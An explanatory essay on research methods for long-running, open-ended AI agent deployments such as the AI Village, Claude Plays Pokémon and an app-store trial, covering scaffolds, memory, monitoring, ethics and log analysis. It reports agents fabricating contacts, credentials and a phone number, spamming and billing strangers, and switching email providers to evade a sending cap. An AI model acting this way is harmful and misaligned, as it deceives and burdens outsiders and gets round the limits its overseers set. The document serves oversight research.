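# Studying AI systems through long-running, open-ended deployment

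## What a long-running deployment study is

In a long-running deployment study, researchers let an AI model work towards a loosely stated goal for days, weeks or months, in a setting where its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, and then examine what it did. In April 2025, the research group AI Digest began one such project, the AI Village, by giving four language models a computer each, web access and a shared group chat, and leaving them to raise money for a charity of their choice. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the models ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, opened a fundraising page and a Twitter account, and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. They didn't work out until day 35, after the fundraiser had ended, that each of them had its own computer, which few people would have thought to test for.

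The researchers choose the goal, the tools and the working hours, then log what the AI systems do without scripting it. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, and the comparison fits most of the method. A fieldworker notices things that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, but has only one village to study and no control group.

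### The parts of an agent

Claude Plays Pokémon is a good worked example because it is simple. David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a program that lets Claude play Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. Anthropic has streamed Claude's attempts publicly since February 2025.

By itself, a language model takes in text and images and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. In the blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze quotes Hershey's account of one such loop, in which a program takes a screenshot of the game, reads more details from the game's memory, and sends both to Claude. In the early runs, Claude then wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose a single button, the program pressed it, and the loop started over.

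The *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness, is everything around the model in this arrangement, including the prompt, the tools, the stored notes, and the schedule. Researchers always observe a model and a scaffold together, and the scaffold can determine the result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before any Claude model finished the sister game, Pokémon Red. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, attributes Gemini's early win to a stronger scaffold.

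An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own memory and history. Ten agents can run on the same model and still be ten instances, because each has encountered different situations.

Those histories must be stored outside the model, because a model retains nothing between runs and within a run can work only with the text that fits into its context window. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing costs of such systems, points out that long-running agents accumulate far more material than one window holds. The scaffold therefore stores notes or summaries, called the *agent memory*, and feeds them back to the model later. Summaries lose information. In the Village, according to Kozobarich, a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" often survives several rounds of condensing while the doubts about it drop out, and the agent treats it as settled in the next session.

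Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a similar problem in a run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lost in a cave named Mt. Moon, Claude let all its Pokémon faint on purpose so that the game would put it back outside. It then deleted all its notes on the cave because it mistakenly believed it had got through. Episodes like this make long runs *path dependent*, meaning that what happens to enter the memory early, or to leave it, affects the rest of the run. Two runs with the same model and prompt can therefore diverge permanently.

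The paragraph that Claude writes before each move is its *chain of thought*. Reading it can help correct a wrong diagnosis of why the model failed. Late in the game, Claude Opus 4.6 spent months on a puzzle that required pushing a boulder onto a floor switch. The LessWrong retrospective says that the model could not see the switch. A viewer who had followed the reasoning text disagreed in the comments, saying that Opus 4.6 had often remarked that the tile looked unusual and had sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but then dismissed it as floor decoration or went to pursue something else. If the viewer is right, the problem was at least partly in the model's reasoning.

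What an agent writes may leave out much of what drives its actions. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that neither a chain of thought nor a model's answers to questions about itself can be relied on alone. They recommend checking both against other evidence, such as what the agent did and the files it left behind.

### Open-world evaluation

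Most testing of AI models uses *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that let researchers compare models. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) places benchmarks and long deployments on a single five-level range. The examples below come mostly from the paper's essay version.

1. Single-turn questions and answers. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, often by multiple choice. Grading is easy, but users rarely talk to a model in multiple-choice questions.
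2. Open-ended chat. WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto accept free-form answers, though still within one turn or a short exchange.
3. Agent benchmarks that score only the outcome. SWE-bench (software repairs) and WebArena (tasks on websites) record whether the agent finished the job and ignore how.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. Evaluators also read the record of the agent's actions, as the research organisation METR does in its work on how long a task agents can complete. The tasks remain predefined and run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.
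5. Open-world evaluations. The agent gets a long, messy, real-world task, the researchers run it once or a few times, and they judge it mainly by reading the logs.

The types of evaluation overlap. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, looks much like an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand, but much like an outcome-only benchmark when a language model grades it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore define the top level by five dimensions and classify an evaluation by its overall pattern across them. Claude Plays Pokémon is an example of how this scoring works.

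| Dimension | What counts towards "open-world" | Claude Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | No, the game runs in a sandbox |
| Complexity and duration | Many interdependent steps; days or weeks of work for a person | Runs last weeks; most children need about 25 hours |
| Number of tasks | One, or few enough to inspect closely | One |
| Human intervention | People may help with obstacles incidental to the skill under test | Unclear |
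| Method of evaluation | Close reading of logs, no single average score | Yes, mostly by watching and reading |

The paper's survey counts Claude Plays Pokémon as open-world despite the sandbox. Human intervention is marked "unclear" here because the paper is inconsistent. Its main text lists human intervention among the reasons for including the project, but its survey table gives the human role as set-up only. Anyone who applies the five dimensions to a published study will have the same problem, since many write-ups do not record who intervened and when.

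Kapoor and colleagues are studying capability, meaning the most that an agent can do when it has enough money and a little help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. For that purpose they need only an *existence proof*, an observation that shows something can happen but not how often. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review, a process of about ten days, with one avoidable intervention by the team. That one success was enough to warn Apple about automated spam, but it could not be used to rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do.

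Long-running deployments are also used to study a model's *disposition*, meaning how it describes itself, what it takes its surroundings to be, and what it chooses when nobody tells it what to choose. This requires a different standard of proof, because an agent calling itself lonely once shows little more than that the behaviour is possible. A claim about disposition needs some idea of how often the behaviour occurs and whether it persists with a different prompt or in a different week.

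*Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it, also matters more when studying disposition than when studying capability. In the iPhone trial, the researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it. They think concealment is increasingly futile, and they argue that an agent which completes a task has shown the capability whether or not it knew about the test. That argument is reasonable for capability, but the same agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the researchers suspect that being told about the evaluation may have been one reason. If they had been studying honesty, they could not have said whether the invented number was typical of the model or a result of their own instructions.

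Researchers can search the logs for remarks like "this must be a test." *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, counts such remarks and treats a high count as a sign that the test scenarios are contrived. It adds that the absence of such remarks is no evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

### Four kinds of study

The AI Village and Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, both put agents into the real world, with live websites and strangers who respond to them. Agents in such studies run into obstacles that a designer would probably not have thought to include. For example, Reddit suspended one of the Village's agents for being a bot just as it was building a reputation there. But researchers cannot repeat a run under the same conditions, because the internet changes from month to month and the strangers are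 different people. When an agent does something odd, they usually cannot remove one suspected cause and try again.

A simulated world restores much of that control. Emergence AI, a New York start-up, began running eight simulated towns in June 2026, as the Hungarian outlet Qubit describes in *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Every town started with the same ten agent profiles, buildings and set of more than 120 tools. Seven towns each ran on a different model, and the eighth used a mix of them. The researchers could also schedule events: fraudulent messages on day 4, a forged circular from the town hall on day 10, and on day 13 a search tool, openly labelled as the product of a hack, that let residents read each other's private diaries.

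These towns had the same map and cast, so neither can explain a difference between two of them. Luck still could, because each model was run in only one town and an early theft may alter everything that follows. The designers also gave the agents a "steal" mode on the payment tool and a separate tool for arson. Agents that burned down a building were therefore using an explicitly labeled option, and it is unknown how far that behavior would carry over to an office or a website.

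Other researchers put people and agents into one chat space. Act I, a community founded in 2024, let people and several models talk as equals, each free to start a conversation or leave it. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Act I*, its organiser contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a researcher submits questions and an assistant answers. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave each agent an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and permanent storage, and connected them all to a private Discord server.

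Shared chat shows how an agent responds when a person presses or misleads it, and how habits pass from one agent to another. Najarro and colleagues' summary of *Agents of Chaos* reports that unsafe instructions and confusion about identity spread between agents through shared chat. It is hard to tell how much of the behaviour in a shared chat comes from the models themselves. Act I ran no unattended exchanges between models, so people influenced whatever the models came to say, and the organiser picked the examples on the funding page.

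In replay, researchers take real conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at some point and have a new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a preview of how a model may behave after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried it on four GPT-5 series models with roughly 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at any data from real use.

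Replay can estimate how often a model misbehaves in a single reply, whereas the other designs mostly cannot measure frequencies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the announcement, also reports that signs of evaluation awareness appear about as often under replay as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. But each replayed conversation ends after the new model writes one reply, because the user's next recorded message was a response to the older model. Replay therefore cannot show how three weeks of a model's own notes would affect it.

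### From chat rooms to standing projects

Hershey began his Pokémon project in June 2024, the same year Act I opened, and at first only people at Anthropic saw it. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude copes with very long tasks. Early on, getting the player's character out of the house counted as progress. The public stream began in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which at one point was stuck in Mt. Moon for nearly 80 hours.

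Later models got further before getting stuck. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 needed just over 50,000 reasoning steps to get through one office building, compared with 29,000 for the entire game up to that point, largely because it ignored objects on the floor, one of which was the key card. A mansion later took it another 112,000. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The retrospective credits better vision and many small gains, but warns against treating the series as a clean measurement. Hershey changed the scaffold along the way. He added a zoom tool and a store for screenshots, allowed more button presses per step, and at some point removed a second Claude that had criticised the first one's play. The models had also clearly absorbed published walkthroughs of the game. Nobody has systematically tested the older models with the newer scaffold,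 because a run takes too long and costs too much.

By 2026 several deployments had become permanent or very large. By the time Kozobarich wrote about the AI Village, it had grown from four agents to 27 and ran eight hours a day. Emergence AI's eight towns followed an earlier round of five worlds in May 2026. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* reports that only one of those five kept a functioning society. The largest recent case is a twelve-week study described in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a paper server and a chat workspace, wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The human operators supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers.

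## Setting up a deployment

Researchers need to settle their question before they choose an agent's tools or working hours, because most other choices follow from it. Kapoor and colleagues describe two projects that did not do this. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents write a web browser over one uninterrupted week. A month later, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) for about $20,000. Both results were impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software for other people to use. Users complained about a welcome page that hung and about a failure to compile "hello world", about the simplest program there is. Neither Lin nor Carlini had made clear what he was measuring, and observers came to sharply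 different conclusions.

The research question also determines how much help an agent should get. A researcher studying capability will want to help the agent past a CAPTCHA to see what it does next, while one studying disposition will mostly want to keep quiet, since every hint from staff makes it harder to tell which ideas were the agent's own.

### Choosing a goal

AI Digest usually gives the agents in the AI Village a new goal on a Monday. Staff post it in the group chat and repeat it in every agent's prompt, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. Some goals call for cooperation, such as organising an event. For others, each agent works on its own project or competes against the rest, as in a chess tournament. A goal usually lasts one to three weeks, according to Kozobarich, though early goals could take longer. By 2026 the Village had been through about 45 goals.

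An assigned goal gives researchers an outcome to examine, and they can set the same goal a year later for newer models. It can't show what agents would do if left to themselves, so every few weeks AI Digest lets the agents choose what to do. Their earlier work still influences what they choose. In July 2025, according to AI Digest's project timeline, the agents had a two-day holiday after a contest to sell merchandise and spent it trying to repair their shops, where the T-shirts came in only one size. AI Digest warns that a language model wrote the timeline's summaries and may have made mistakes. If this account is right, the agents' choice depended a good deal on what was already in their memories.

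The wording of a goal also matters. The company Bottleneck Labs told one agent to grow a business "as much as possible, now" and later told seven others to make as much money as they could. Neither instruction limited the means. Some of those agents spammed strangers, which shows how they behave when told to maximise, but they may behave differently when asked to run a decent small business.

### The agents' surroundings

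A closed world is better for comparing models because every run can start from the same state, as in the eight simulated towns that Qubit describes. The open internet is better for finding out how an agent copes with the unexpected, but researchers there can't make the event they are interested in happen. Kapoor and colleagues ran their iPhone trial partly to see how an agent deals with a review process it doesn't control, but Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to answer one. An agent with internet access may also find a ready-made solution to its task, which makes it hard to tell whether it could have solved a new problem of the same kind.

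The Village is on the open internet. Each agent has its own Linux computer, where it can install any software, a Google account for email and documents, and a GitHub account for code. The agents share a group chat and can publish websites. At every step, the scaffold prompts the model with a description of its situation and tools, its memory, recent chat messages, its latest actions and thoughts, and a new screenshot.

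A scaffold this general lets agents pursue very different goals, and AI Digest doesn't have to wonder whether an agent's performance came from a tool a programmer built for a specific game. The scaffold may also hold the models back. To check, AI Digest added a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, staff noticed no major difference in competence, which is reassuring but is only an impression of one pair of agents. The scaffold also varies slightly between models. Gemini agents get extra reminders about clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images, works only through typed commands. These differences could explain some of the contrasts between models in the Village.

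### One agent or several

Researchers need several agents to study how agents influence one another, but one may be enough if they only want to know what an agent can accomplish. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that in a few side experiments a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. Working in a group can also make agents less effective. OpenAI's o3 once made up a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours.

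Shared chat can also help agents. In a contest to complete as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored better than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried. The repeat is a useful model for other studies because it changed only whether the agents could chat with each other.

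As the Village grew, AI Digest usually split the chat into two rooms. The #best room holds the most capable model from each leading company plus the best open-source model, and the remaining agents share #rest. This keeps weaker models from distracting the strongest ones and lets staff watch both groups.

With few exceptions, the Village has one instance of each model. Tekofsky points out that this makes it hard to separate a model's habits from the effects of what happened to one agent. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a system bug. Nobody knows whether a fresh instance would have developed the same expectation. For a study of disposition, five copies of one model with separate memories would probably be more useful than five different models.

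### People in the chat

At first, anyone watching the Village could write in the group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The early agents were so poor at using computers that they needed the help. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, once it judged that the models could manage alone. Its own accounts differ on the date. Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in July, while Binksmith says it stayed open until August.

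Two fundraisers show that an audience can affect a deployment's results. In 2025, the agents raised about $2,000 with people in the chat. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510 in a closed chat. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the main reason is that fewer people followed along, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because AI agents had become less of a novelty. The 2025 total therefore partly reflected the audience.

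Agents still have some contact with people when the chat is closed. They read websites and receive emails, and strangers sometimes write to them with advice. Researchers who want to study both open and closed chats can run them side by side, and the Village now has a smaller side project with 11 agents that is open to people.

### Keeping a memory

After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts a Village agent to write down everything worth keeping from its current context. The new entry goes at the end of the existing memory, and the agent starts a fresh session with the updated memory in its prompt. When the memory grows too long, the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten it. AI Digest sets a minimum length for the shortened version so that an agent can't discard most of its memory at once.

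This means the agent decides what it will know later, and it sometimes chooses badly. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. As a partial remedy, an agent can submit a question about a range of dates, and a second model reads the full chat transcript from that period and answers it. But the agent will only ask if it suspects it has forgotten something.

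AI Digest keeps each agent's memory from one goal to the next, and an agent that has left can return with its memory intact. This suits a project studying what develops over months. A researcher studying how a model handles one particular goal would do better to wipe the memory first, or to run one agent with its history and another without.

### Duration and budget

The Village has more agents and longer hours than when it started. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, it began with GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. It now runs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific time every weekday, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village.

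| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| Summer 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The total has risen from 8 agent-hours a day to 216. In June 2026, Binksmith put computing and infrastructure costs at around $10,000 a month. With 15 agents working four hours a day on about 22 weekdays, that is a little under $8 per agent-hour. If the rate has held, 27 agents working eight hours a day cost about $36,000 a month. This is a rough estimate, because models differ in price and AI Digest has not published a newer figure. The essay *My pitch for the AI Village* argues for spending much more, about $4 million a year, though its author calls that figure a wild guess.

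Calendar time is a poor measure of how much an agent does. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-model run, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Researchers should report active hours or the number of actions alongside the number of days, so that studies can be compared.

A deadline can also affect behaviour. Bottleneck Labs reports that its first agent changed its product's price six times in the last 12 hours of a 24-hour run and ended by giving the product away. The company attributes this to panic, but that is a guess because it has no matching run without a deadline.

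### What to tell the agent

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent it was being evaluated, partly so they could explain the scoring. Unnecessary requests for human help would count against it, but asking a person to solve a CAPTCHA would not. They worried that without this explanation, the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should.

The researchers suspect that disclosing the evaluation contributed to the agent inventing a phone number. The scoring rule is at least as plausible a cause, because it penalizes needless questions and so gives the agent some reason not to ask. Researchers could separate the two by disclosing the evaluation in a run without the penalty.

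An agent may suspect it is being tested even if researchers don't mention a test. Tekofsky found that by late 2025 the Village's agents often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, although they were dealing with real websites and real people. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may think the people are too. It therefore seems wise to state in the prompt that the people the agent emails are real, whatever else researchers leave out.

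### When staff may step in

In June 2026, the agents worked 20 hours a week. After announcing the goal, AI Digest typically sent them one to four messages a week. Staff step in when the scaffold breaks, or when an agent is confused about its environment because nobody explained it. They sometimes step in when agents stray far from the goal, but often they let them carry on to see what happens. The agents can also email staff. Every staff message appears in the public chat, so outside readers can see which of the agents' steps followed one. Readers will find it harder to tell why staff corrected one detour and not another, so it would help to write a rule for when to step in before the deployment starts.

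Removing an agent is also an intervention. AI Digest retired Grok 4 because it couldn't work the tools, and o3 because it kept spreading made-up information over several months. Both decisions were reasonable for a project that has to keep going, but they made the agents in the later Village a selected group, so some of the improvement in the group's conduct may come from the selection.

### CRUX #1 from start to finish

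The iPhone trial is the first experiment of CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. Kapoor and colleagues documented the trial's set-up unusually well. They wanted to know whether an agent could publish an app in Apple's App Store, including handling the forms, certificates and privacy policy. They cared less about the programming, so they asked for a simple app. They counted the trial as a success if the app was published, and recorded how often a person had to help.

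The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had a Mac virtual machine with administrator rights, could see the screen and control the mouse, and had Gmail, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. The team then held two dry runs, which exposed several faults in the scaffold. Neither used Apple's submission system, so no reviewer spent time on a rehearsal.

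In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. It then waited ten days for approval. The app works except for its sound switch, and one screenshot in its store listing has visible formatting errors.

People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or the team's own set-up caused four of these interventions. For example, Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive steps such as two-factor authentication, and the OpenClaw software crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it had already received. A team member suggested reusing them, but the agent searched its memory only briefly and didn't try to sign in. It resumed work when it found a working access key in a hidden folder. A study could accurately report either five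 interventions or one, so it has to say what it counts.

The agent used a made-up phone number, which Apple accepted. The team checked on the agent once a day and found the number only in a later log review. Because nobody had stepped in, the incident did not count as an intervention. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that they needed to monitor actions as they happen, perhaps with a second agent that flags unusual ones.

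The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went to status checks. The team had set the agent to wake every five minutes, or 2,880 times in ten days, so each check cost about $0.34.

| Time between checks | Checks in ten days | Cost of checks | Total with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (as run) | 2,880 | $975 | $1,000 |
| 30 minutes (OpenClaw's default) | 480 | $163 | $188 |
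| 1 hour | 240 | $81 | $106 |

Hourly checks would have saved nearly $900, and the agent would have learned of the approval at most an hour late. The $0.34 is an average, because the cost per check changed during the run. Partway through, the agent began giving the checks to subagents that didn't carry its whole history, and it shortened its daily memory files. The running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour, or from about $2.92 to $0.25 per check. If the drop happened all at once, it came after roughly eight hours (8 × $35 + 232 × $3 = $976).

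The agent reduced its spending without being asked. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately allowed a generous budget, but a team with less money should set an alarm on the hourly cost, because an agent in a long run can incur most of its cost while waiting.

### People outside the study

The two runs by Bottleneck Labs show what can happen to strangers when an agent has money, email and few restrictions. The company wrote both accounts, so readers largely have to trust it on the figures and on how quickly it responded, although it has published the agents' logs from the second run.

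Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a deployment in which one agent had 24 hours, $350 and control of a small iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent couldn't post on Reddit or the product-listing site Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from placing advertisements. It then sent a great many emails to the app's test users. To raise the user numbers, it also spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers and gave them an incentive to buy the app. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome to promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed, and when a bot filter stopped the agent, he agreed to post the message himself. The app gained five users and no revenue.

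Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the company then repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each 72 hours and $300. This time the agents could also issue invoices through the payment service Stripe. Together they sent 2,797 emails. An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from public threads on the forum Hacker News and pushed a résumé service on them. One recipient complained on the forum about getting roughly three messages a day.

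An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second provider, which temporarily blocked it after another 113 messages. It then realised that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, and sent 50 strangers bills of $49 to $599 for work they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The invoices came to $12,431, including $81 billed by the Grok agent, and nobody paid. Bottleneck Labs says it stopped the run when complaints arrived, voided every invoice and disabled the email accounts.

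*Spending limits* did little to protect the people the agents dealt with, because an agent can send someone a bill without spending anything. The $300 accounts did cap what each agent could lose, and the seven agents together spent only about $360, compared with about $2,800 in model fees that the accounts didn't cover. A cap on email also failed, because the agent found another channel. Researchers have to restrict actions such as contacting a stranger or asking for payment across every tool that could perform them.

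*Live monitoring* has to be quick enough to prevent or limit harm. Bottleneck Labs says it learned of the spam from the people receiving it. After agents in the Village sent unsolicited emails to strangers, AI Digest told them to request approval before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and staff approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient.

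Requiring staff approval for outreach is the better arrangement, but it has gaps. As Binksmith describes it, when staff refuse a message, the agent is told not to send it, so the system depends on the agent obeying. Agents don't need approval to send replies or to message AI agents outside the Village, though many of those outside agents have owners who might object. Approval also changes the data, because staff preferences influence which messages get sent.

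*Consent* is easiest to get when the group is small. *What a group of AI agents talked about*, in The Indian Express, describes an experiment in which the investor Dorothy Chang put 14 agents in a chatroom while their owners had dinner together. She limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and let the agents share only information their owners had cleared. On the open internet, nobody can ask every stranger for consent beforehand, but people can still expect the truth when an agent recruits them. When the Village's agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, staff had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

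*Disclosure* can happen during an interaction or after it. When the Village's agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for donations in a forum area for bots, it began by saying that it was an AI and that AI Digest ran the project, so readers could decide whether to engage. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about their results four weeks before publishing them, because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps. This gave Apple time to prepare, but it was too late for the reviewer to decide whether to take part.

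The argument for accepting some of these burdens is that other people will release such agents anyway, with less care, and a small trial can provide a warning. This argument works well for CRUX #1, which took up one app review and gave Apple information it could use. It also works, up to a point, for the first Bottleneck Labs run, which showed that an agent under pressure to grow a business may spam people. It is weaker for the second run, because the company already had that result. The second run added more models, more time and a way to send bills, but one run per model can't support a ranking. The company could have tested much of the same behaviour by routing outgoing mail and invoices to inboxes that it controlled.

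Duties to outsiders continue after an agent stops, because the logs contain their names and messages. AI Digest shares the Village's records only with researchers whose applications it has approved. Its *AI Village dataset* requires them to agree not to re-identify anyone. AI Digest has also removed passwords and replaced some screenshots that showed personal information. Bottleneck Labs, by contrast, named the founder of the patient group in its public post and reproduced his emails with the agent.

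## Recording and measuring behaviour over weeks

A long deployment produces more material than anyone can read. The AI Village dataset, which AI Digest updates roughly weekly, contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. Researchers have to search a record this large, and they can't find anything they didn't save.

### What to store

| Record | What is hard to settle without it |
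|---|---|
| Actions and tool outputs | Whether the agent did what it reported |
| Screenshots | Whether the agent misread its screen |
| Messages, with sender and time | Which agent first made a false claim |
| Agent memory after every change | When a guess became a remembered fact |
| Chain of thought | Whether the agent wrote down a reason for acting |
| Exact prompt at each step | What information the model had when it acted |
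| Every human intervention | Which steps followed a hint |
| Every change to prompts, tools or models | Whether a new habit came from the scaffold |

An agent's own account can't replace these records. AI Digest warns that agents sometimes misread or misreport events, and advises researchers to check the agents' statements against the screenshots. The dataset's daily summaries are also a weak source, because a language model wrote them without access to the contents of the computer sessions. The public files omit the exact prompts, which AI Digest may share separately with researchers it has vetted.

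Tool outputs can matter in unexpected ways. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents. AgentHarm's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

Old versions of the agent's memory are also worth storing. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how OpenAI's o3 got stuck while opening a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that o3 later condensed its memory and lost the fact that such details were invented. Only comparing successive versions could confirm this, because an invented name looks like any other fact in the last version.

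Accounts of long runs can easily leave out human interventions. A survey table by Kapoor and colleagues lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", which omits the viewers in the early group chat and the staff's steering messages. A reader who relied on the table would think the agents had worked more independently than they did. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long runs, extracts operators' messages, their answers to the agent's questions and their decisions on tool use, and places human input on the same timeline as the agent's turns. It can find only messages marked as human in the log, so the scaffold has to mark them during the run.

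AI Digest also keeps a dated changelog of edits to the Village's prompts, tools, memory system and line-up, and tells researchers to read it before they draw conclusions about behaviour over time. If an agent stops emailing strangers, for example, the cause may be an edit to its instructions rather than a change in the agent's habits.

### From a log to a finding

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommend reading some logs by hand before designing a search. In their example, an agent performed unexpectedly poorly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. They read some low-scoring attempts and found that the agent had sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because models word refusals in many ways. To find behaviour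 like this, researchers need to have a language model search the logs and give it a written definition of the behaviour.

The definition of a behaviour should describe something that two readers could agree on. "The agent wrote that it would invent a figure, and then presented the figure as real" is much easier to check than "The agent was deceptive", which is too vague. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with the old attempts to teach apes language, urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to avoid "unwarranted mentalistic language". A narrow definition leaves some cases out, so researchers have to list those cases in the write-up.

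After the search, people should read samples of both what the model flagged and what it didn't. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated populations of agents, automates part of this checking. A model tags events in each agent's log, then compares the tags with the raw log and corrects them. That probably removes careless errors, but a model that misinterprets a tag the first time may well do so again when checking.

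Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of a flagged moment and oversampling any rare category that matters. Anyone who oversamples has to correct for it before reporting a rate.

### The AI Village's deception review

AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' chains of thought for signs of intentional deception. According to Tekofsky's report on the Village's first nine months, AI Digest found 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

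This is strong evidence that the behaviour occurs. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which Tekofsky wrote before the review, says that AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a single case. Some of the 64 cases may have happened after that post, but the contrast suggests that watching a deployment is a poor way to find rare behaviour.

As a frequency, the figure is much weaker. Neither post explains how the search worked, whether people checked the 64 cases, or how many cases the search missed. Two quantities would help. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the search flags. The estimated number of real cases is then

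flagged cases × precision ÷ recall.

The precision and recall values below are assumptions, chosen to show how far the estimate can move.

| Precision | Recall | Estimated cases | Rate per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100% | 50% | 128 | 1 in 850 |
| 75% | 50% | 96 | 1 in 1,140 |
| 100% | 10% | 640 | 1 in 170 |

Precision is easy to measure here, since one person could read all 64 cases in a day or so. Recall takes far more work to measure, because any missed cases are among the other 108,936 summaries. Suppose someone reads 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and finds no missed case. The *rule of three* then limits how common missed cases could be. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the event has probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.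 Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

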